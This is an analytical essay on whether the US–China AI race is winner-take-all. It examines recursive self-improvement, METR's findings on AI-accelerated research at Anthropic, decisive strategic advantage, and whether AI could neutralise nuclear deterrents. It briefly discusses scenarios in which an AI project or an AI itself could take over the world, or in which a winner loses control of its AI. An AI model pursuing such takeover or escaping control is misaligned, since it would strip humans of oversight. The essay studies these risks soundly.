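# Is the AI race winner-take-all, and does the side that wants it more win?

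## What would it mean to win an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between countries, or between companies, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians and executives mostly use the phrase for the rivalry between the United States and China. They usually mean that the race is winner-take-all, meaning that one side wins and keeps its advantage while the others get little or nothing. They often also assume that determination decides the outcome, so the country that wants leadership in AI more will beat a country that started ahead.

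At present the United States is ahead. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, credits it with about 75 per cent of the world's compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs AI) as of May 2025, against 15 per cent for China. China's frontier models, meaning its entries among the most capable models in existence, trail the American ones "but not by years", in the words of Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

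### What the prize is supposed to be

The best-known statement of the stakes is Vladimir Putin's. He told pupils on 1 September 2017, in a lesson opening the Russian school year, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), credited the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In a less-quoted part of the lesson, according to GantNews, Putin added that no single "pair of hands" should hold a monopoly, and that Russia would share the technology with the world if it led. Russia was not leading at the time, so the promise committed it to little, but it seems at odds with his better-known remark.

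In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it just as it won the space race. They said that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", from chips to models to applications, will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This prize is more ordinary than the one Putin described, because a dominant exporter could hope for much the same, apart from the military benefits.

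By 2026, US officials were claiming higher stakes for the race. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in March that the country ahead in AI would become the leading military power (National Herald, *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*). Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Anews, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). Later that month he said the race would have only a winner and a loser, and he doubted that anyone could come second (Moskovsky Komsomolets, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that the large American defence budget would not help (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

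These statements are poor evidence about AI itself, because the speakers were trying to make a point. Trump was answering a question about whether the industry should slow down. Bloomberg interpreted Bessent's words as a message to Americans who object to data centres in their neighbourhoods, and NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Two months later, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he described a dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence" in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models and warn each other of serious incidents, but would not commit to slowing down. Someone who took the September remark literally would be unlikely to compare testing methods with the other side, unless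 he also thought that some dangers of AI threaten both.

Industry figures have their own versions of winning. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", as quoted in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. Jensen Huang, who founded the chipmaker Nvidia and led it until he resigned in November 2026, as Croucher recounts in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026), has called the competition an "infinite game", one played in order to keep playing. He wants reach, arguing in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that restrictions on American suppliers give the Chinese firm Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. Nvidia stood to gain from that argument. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen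 Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), points to the billions of dollars at stake in chip sales to China.

The Chinese government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy has a different goal, which is to spread AI throughout industry, public services and daily life. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans in nearly every intellectual field. Still, Victor Gao, of the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a conference that China will never let any country achieve AI dominance, according to NDTV Profit. Gao does not speak for the government, but the aim he describes differs from winning, because a country may work very hard to stop anyone else from winning without expecting to win itself.

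### Three things people call a race

Roggeveen finds the word "race" unsatisfactory because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and a decisive advantage for the winner. The race to land people on the Moon had a finish line, and everyone could see who crossed it and when. Axios observes that nobody has set an equally clear objective for AI. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. But companies and experts define AGI differently, so two of them could look at the same model and disagree about whether the race was over.

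An arms competition may never end. For decades after 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union each expanded their nuclear arsenals in response to the other. Each acquired a second-strike force, weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither could win by striking first. Such competitions can start without anyone wanting them. If one state builds up its arms for its own safety, its neighbour may see a threat and respond in kind, which political scientists call a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues fear that AI will produce an intense one, because the mere possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world gives every other country a reason to hurry.

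Some races are contests for market share. Huang's example is 5G, the mobile network technology in which, he says, the United States made a mistake that it must not repeat with AI. Suppliers of network equipment divide the world's customers among themselves, and the shares shift from year to year, so the runner-up still has a business. Trump's doubt that anyone can finish second makes sense for a race to a finish line, but very little sense for a contest over market share.

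The Action Plan mixes all three kinds of race. It compares AI to the space race and calls for exporting American AI to allies. In its opening quotation, Trump calls on the country to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, which, unlike a Moon landing, has to be kept up. The right policy depends on the kind of race. If it is a sprint to superintelligence, selling China advanced chips could help it win, but if it is a contest for market share, refusing to sell them gives away customers. Much of the American disagreement over export controls is about which of these races the country is in.

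Wang would rather speak of winning "the AI future" than of winning a race. For the United States, that would mean more electricity, a revived manufacturing base, and companies and workers who use AI. Economists call this spread of a technology through an economy diffusion. The word also refers to a technology's spread to rival producers, which is how a leader loses the lead it profits from by using the technology throughout its own economy.

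### Bombs and stealth bombers

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether AI could have a finish line that nobody has marked. He starts with ordinary inventions, arguing that each left the overall balance of power roughly where it was. Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich from cars, but Toyota came along later and did as well. Computers took a long series of small improvements by many people, and the centre of chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan.

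Alexander argues that nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or lacks them. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse, less stealthy planes. When it built the atomic bomb, its rivals had only conventional bombs, because there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI. This might matter in a badly timed war, but otherwise the country could steal the technology and catch up.

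Alexander allowed one exception. AI systems might become good enough to speed up the research that produces their successors, so that each generation builds a better one sooner. If this recursive self-improvement accelerated sharply once AI crossed some threshold, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships. Such a "hard takeoff" is the only case in which a single point would separate having the decisive technology from having nothing. He was sceptical that it would happen with AI of the present type, because compute so often limits progress.

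He then argues that people who want to race face a dilemma. If AI is a normal technology, losing the race is no disaster, so there is time to be careful. If a hard takeoff is coming, the race is real, but AI would leap overnight from slightly above human ability to something godlike. Nobody would have a chance to correct it, and the winner would very probably lose control of it. He therefore objects when people dismiss the danger of uncontrolled AI by saying AI is just another technology, then refuse any delay by saying America must win. He does grant that there would be a good reason to race if some developers knew how to make a powerful AI do what they intend, since it would be better for them to build it before developers who did not care about this.

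Alexander's dilemma is strong, but his division into sudden and gradual does not settle what would happen in some cases in between. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that does not depend on an overnight leap. On that view, once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest widens at a growing rate, and a few months' head start could become impossible to make up. The process might take a year or more, which would leave some time to correct mistakes but perhaps too little for a rival to catch up. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents.

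Alexander separates technologies that a country either has or lacks from those that improve by degrees, but this distinction doesn't determine who ends up with the advantage. The atomic bomb clearly belongs to the first group, yet the American monopoly on it ended. Roggeveen distinguishes by circumstances instead, saying that being first mattered enormously in the middle of a world war, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. Technologies that improve by degrees can also leave one side far ahead. Alexander mentions Taiwan's place in chip manufacturing almost as a curiosity, but chip technology improved by small steps and production still became heavily concentrated there.

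### Four claims in one

The popular picture of the race bundles together four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. A lead in AI grows, or at least persists.
2. The leader can turn its lead into lasting power.
3. The country with the best models gets the largest benefit from AI.
4. Resolve outweighs a head start.

A lead in the AI race is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Segal thinks that self-improving AI and the huge cost of building models could widen this gap so much that middle-sized powers never catch up. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, shrink the gap. Chinese developers release many of them, and a leader that did the same would be giving its lead away. A follower can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. The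 Straits Times reported that in September 2026 American agencies accused several Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models.

A lasting lead in AI does not by itself give the leader power over its rivals. The strongest version of the second claim is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for technological superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. Amadori and colleagues divide the route there into three stages: the leader's AI research has to pull ahead, the leader has to turn that research into weapons or defences its rivals cannot match, and it then has to use them or threaten to. Even a permanent lead would not be enough if rivals kept a working nuclear deterrent, though a brief lead might be if the leader could act before rivals caught up.

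The White House's own Action Plan casts doubt on the claim about benefits. It says the bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations. If that is right, a country could trail slightly in models for years and still gain more from them than the leader, as the middle powers in Segal's account hope to do.

Resolve is how much a side values winning and how much it will give up to win. Evidence of it has to date from before anyone knew the result, because resolve is easy to find in a winner afterwards. It differs from effort, which is a side's resources multiplied by the share of them it commits. On Segal's figures, the United States had five times China's compute in May 2025, so China would have had to commit five times as large a share to match American effort, measured in compute alone. If the United States committed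 more than a fifth of its compute, China could not have matched it without more chips, however determined it was.

The claim that a lead reinforces itself also conflicts with the claim that the more determined side wins. A follower's determination comes too late to matter if the lead is already reinforcing itself, and if determination could still overturn that lead, no leader would ever be safe. Both claims can be true only if they apply in sequence, with determination deciding who first reaches the point where progress reinforces itself and the lead deciding the outcome after that. The official American position, that the country is far ahead of China but must not pause, has to rest on something like this.

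## Can a lead of a few months grow until no one can catch up?

A lead in AI could first grow through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next. Later, AI could run factories and robots that build more chips, power plants and robots. If both steps worked, a country that started a few months ahead could end up with most of the world's research capacity and then most of its industry.

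### How better models lead to better models

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the first step into a cycle of smaller ones. Researchers look for ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, which the paper calls raising algorithmic efficiency. By one measure, the compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms, together with more compute for training, produce more capable models, which then help researchers find the next improvement.

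Whether the loop speeds up depends on the strength of each link. The economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by one per cent. They multiply the elasticities around the loop to get its overall strength, then add another elasticity for the effect of past discoveries on the next one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this last elasticity is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so steady growth takes ever more researchers. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with no extra people or chips. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential, multiplying by the same factor in every period. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless someone adds people or chips.

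Automating research would therefore not be enough by itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if machines did all of the research, each improvement could still be harder than the last.

AI's part in AI research has grown fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that staff at the company, which makes the Claude models, wrote all the code themselves in 2021–2023, and that AI agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American lab's effective workforce will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. According to Mint's *AI's role in building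 AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, though an agent is not equivalent to a researcher.

Human work can still limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 16-hour job writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The job still takes nine hours, because the other eight are unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

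Experiments need compute as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A hundred thousand automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so a lab that discovered them would gain little until it had more chips. Good training data could also run short.

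AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A test by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that the easy gains run out quickly. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to improve NanoGPT, a small training project that contributors had already made 33 times faster in 82 steps. The models worked alone, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard.

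The need to build factories limits the second step, automated industry. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and richer AI companies can buy more chips. But making and running more chips requires building chip plants, power stations and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

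These limits make a runaway lead less likely, but they don't necessarily help a follower. If compute limits research, the side with more compute has the advantage, and by Segal's figures that is the United States.

### A follower four months behind

If two developers follow the same path and one is exactly four months behind, the gap in capability between them at any moment is the amount the leader improved over the previous four months.

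If both sides' capability doubles every four months, a leader who is four months ahead stays twice as capable as the follower, while the absolute gap between them keeps growing.

Suppose instead that capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the date in months and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. This is a simple description of progress that keeps speeding itself up, though it must fail at some point before T because no real quantity becomes infinite. A follower four months behind has a capability of 1/(T − t + 4), so the leader's capability is (T − t + 4)/(T − t) times as large. That ratio is 1.33 twelve months before T, 2 four months before, and 5 one month before.

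If progress levels off, the follower approaches the same ceiling as the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities returns toward 1. The same happens if growth never stops but its percentage rate falls toward zero. For example, if capability grows with the square of time, a four-month lead gives a ratio of 2.25 after 12 months of the leader's progress and 1.23 after 40 months.

So whether the contest is winner-take-all depends on the shape of growth, which may be hard to recognise early on. With a year to go, the leader on the accelerating path is only a third ahead, less than on the exponential path, and the follower could easily think it was keeping up. Anthropic has described three futures that roughly match these curves, according to The Decoder. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI keeps making research more efficient while people direct it. In the third, AI improves itself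 without them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and believes it is on the second path.

Yet the lead in months stays at four in all three cases. One month before T, the leader is five times as capable as the follower, but the follower will reach that level four months later. If both follow the same path, the leader never gets too far ahead for the follower to catch up. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those four months to stop the follower, by military or other means.

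The lead does grow if the follower improves more slowly, even without acceleration. If the leader doubles its capability every four months and the follower every six, a capability ratio of 2 becomes 4 after a year, and the time the follower needs to match the leader's current level grows from six months to twelve. Theft can shrink the lead. If copying brought the follower to within one month of the leader, the ratio with a month to go would be 2 instead of 5.

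These ratios also depend on how one measures capability, which has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure it is 2.7 times as capable. Few people who have used both would say the difference is that large. A ratio of 5 may therefore mean a huge advantage or a much smaller one.

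### Leads in ideas and leads in months

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader could win decisively even if AI progress was gradual. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In that scenario, he saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could take over the world if it chose to.

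He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier, since one warship of a new type could beat a fleet of the old type. If everything moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if everything moves 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. The comparison is loose, because an army sent back 30 years would find nobody able to supply its fuel and spare parts.

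To explain how a project could stay that far ahead, he used a model in which every project can use public discoveries, but the leader also has the most secret discoveries of its own. It therefore has the most to build on, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. Investors could support it for years while it sold nothing. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would stay much the same.

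One objection is that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Kokotajlo replied that technology leaks far more from a whole economy than from one AI project. Another objection is that the other projects could pool their research and shut the leader out. He thought this would be harder than forming a trade bloc, because AI research depends on a few very able people talking face to face.

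Kokotajlo found a more serious problem himself. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains ten ideas a month, so the lead is three months. If the follower's research speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas are a lead of only nine days.

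He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The leader's lead in time likewise stays the same if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the projects are like cars pushed by a strong wind. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

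He still believed that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. A reader asked whether that advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and he answered "Maybe". If 30 secret ideas are enough to defeat a rival, it matters less that they amount to a lead of only nine days, though the leader would have to use them within that time.

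### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. But once AI and robots could do all cognitive and physical work, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up. Forethought models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. This is the 1/(T − t) curve again, with T = 1/(kY₀). Doubling the starting output halves T, so the larger economy pulls away even if both get the technology on the same day. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

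Countries that trade freely grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, a country or bloc needs to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. This must mean an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, since eight times the current share would be 200 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

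However, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States broke off trade, it would have to rediscover what foreign companies know, such as how the Dutch company ASML builds chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that this might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. It is not convinced by the objection, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover, and the United States might get favourable terms just by threatening to break off trade.

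Forethought takes the spread of technology to rivals much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and American companies would compete to sell them the technology. For example, American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, most of the robots would be too, as would the robots they went on to build. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban American companies from making many profitable sales, accepting a loss to America so that other countries would lose more. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most plausibly by an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

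Members of such a bloc might worry that part of the bloc will later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop it from splitting.

Space might make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that already produced 90 per cent of world output could claim 90 per cent of the rest. That would preserve its dominance, but a country that wasn't already dominant would have to claim a larger share of space than its share of output to become so. Forethought leaves open whether arriving first would make that possible.

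Industrial growth is also slow by the standards of an AI race. Forethought considers a company that briefly has a monopoly on advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought has since become more optimistic about the speed, because it expects a burst of AI research to come first and produce better technology. Still, if capital doubles once a year, a leader adds only about a quarter to its capital in four months. To outgrow everyone else, the leader would need either a research lead that lasts for years or capital that doubles far more often than once a year.

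### How much has AI sped up AI research?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated when the research loop would sustain itself. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had grown at the same rate, tripling every year, and estimated that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability, on their exponential scale, by about 6.5 per cent. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch index increases research productivity by at least 15 per cent, because 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

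To see how close AI is to that threshold, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or about 9 per cent a point. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

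This estimate is fragile. The engineers probably overstated their gains, so the true figure may be below 9 per cent. But the paper cites an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency, counting every kind of improvement, rises tenfold a year. Using Ho's figure instead of the tripling, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. Cunningham and a co-author, Parker Whitfill, had called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

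Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month later, the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint explains that Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

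These two findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. Claude may lead the easier tasks while the harder ones still limit the overall speed. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had inferred a larger effect from the fact that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). Assuming that each line was as good as before, he calculated that a researcher's output had more than doubled, though others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, a company whose researchers get twice as much done may not progress twice as fast, because the experiments still have to run on the chips it has.

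In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

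METR's result doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in August, because the two made different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would have been without AI. If AI caused 80 per cent of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double.

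thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sets METR's 1.9 beside estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 in Anthropic's own recent documents, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is a lot to build on these numbers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

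The index is also skewed towards tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first in such areas, including software and mathematics, than in all areas at once. A leader could then pull far ahead in writing code and proving theorems while its advantage in work that is harder to check hardly changed.

Even without self-sustaining acceleration, a one-time doubling of the pace of progress could greatly lengthen a lead or shorten it, depending on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose the leader speeds up by 1.9 times and a follower four months behind doesn't speed up at all. After a year, the follower would need about 15 months at its own pace to reach the point the leader has reached, nearly four times the original gap. If both speed up by 1.9 times, the follower would cover the original four-month gap in about two months.

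At least one rival, OpenAI, seems to be getting the speedup too. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that other labs have sped up less than Anthropic, or only that METR had seen Anthropic's unreleased models and not theirs.

Anthropic is trying to keep some of its advantage to itself. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving others a roadmap to go faster, which would increase the dangers (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Whatever the motive, this is the hoarding that Kokotajlo's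 argument requires. It also makes the lead harder to see from outside, so a follower may not be able to tell whether it is two months behind or fifteen. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

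## Could the leader turn a temporary lead into lasting control?

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, would give the leader lasting control, but it means having enough power for complete world domination, which is very hard to achieve. Mateusz, who examined the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three wars as failures. He thinks that imposing American values on a rival such as China, without causing morally unacceptable harm, would take more power than any country has ever had.

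Such an advantage depends on the gap between the two sides as well as on how good the leader's AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A follower can therefore stay independent without catching up, as long as it stays close enough.

### The Gulf War comparison

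Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in AI could become large enough to give the leader lasting control. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences, and at least roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

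He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists might produce a century of military progress in under a decade. Kokotajlo converted calendar time into progress in the same way. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead is worth only 40 months of ordinary progress, much less than the coalition had. A lead of years might be enough, but Kokotajlo came to think it would be very hard to keep one while progress was that fast.

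Even with equipment it already had, the coalition spent about five months moving forces to the Gulf and more than five weeks bombing before the ground war began. A country whose AI has just designed a better weapon would be starting from only a design. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that someone must then build factories, get people who want different things to agree on thousands of small decisions, and teach an army to use the weapon. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to take over much of this work, but he thinks the resulting economic boom could take up to a decade to leave other countries far behind.

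The war also left Saddam Hussein in power, since the coalition had set out only to drive him from Kuwait. When the United States removed him in 2003, it ended up in the long war that Mateusz counts as a failure. Being able to destroy an army in 100 hours didn't give the United States control of Iraq.

Most importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon contrasts it with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, yet is quite secure against invasion because it could destroy cities in return. Before nuclear weapons, a state that size would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. If nuclear weapons still protect a country from an opponent with superintelligence, even a much richer and better-armed leader can't invade its rival.

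Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection and claimed that the leader's advantage would hold even against nuclear forces. In his view, better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking.

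### A year ahead, and then what?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of the race what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could hack or bomb China's AI projects, share or license its own AI to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 per cent until China reached AGI too. Gwern expects the victory itself to send other countries racing, because they would know that AGI was possible and could steal or imitate the first one.

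He also asks who would carry out the plan. The people now building AI would not be the ones to order an air strike, and governments tend to choose easier options that postpone the decision. Leaving the plan to the AGI does not help if the only plans that would work are ones the government already refuses to carry out. A superintelligence might find an option that nobody has listed, but a country that counts on this is racing without knowing what it would do if it won.

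Waiting is the easiest of these choices because it needs no preparation and provokes nobody, but it also does the least to preserve the lead. Growing by 10 per cent in a year would give the leader's economy far too little to dominate its rivals. A government that is ahead may well wait anyway, since the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

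### Disarming a nuclear rival

The leader's most ambitious option is to remove its rival's nuclear deterrent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this. The leader could destroy every weapon before launch, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

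Missile submarines are generally the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help find them by combining many faint signals, such as sonar readings, small disturbances in the magnetic field around a steel hull, and satellite images of the wake on the surface. Underwater drones could add more signals.

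But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most of them can't travel far or communicate secretly over long distances. Some of the sensors would have to be in waters where the other side could remove them. The defender could also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. At the pace Aschenbrenner imagines, though, 20 years of progress in detection might take only two. Stefanick's forecast is therefore reassuring only if AI also speeds up progress in hiding submarines, or if progress in detection doesn't speed up that much.

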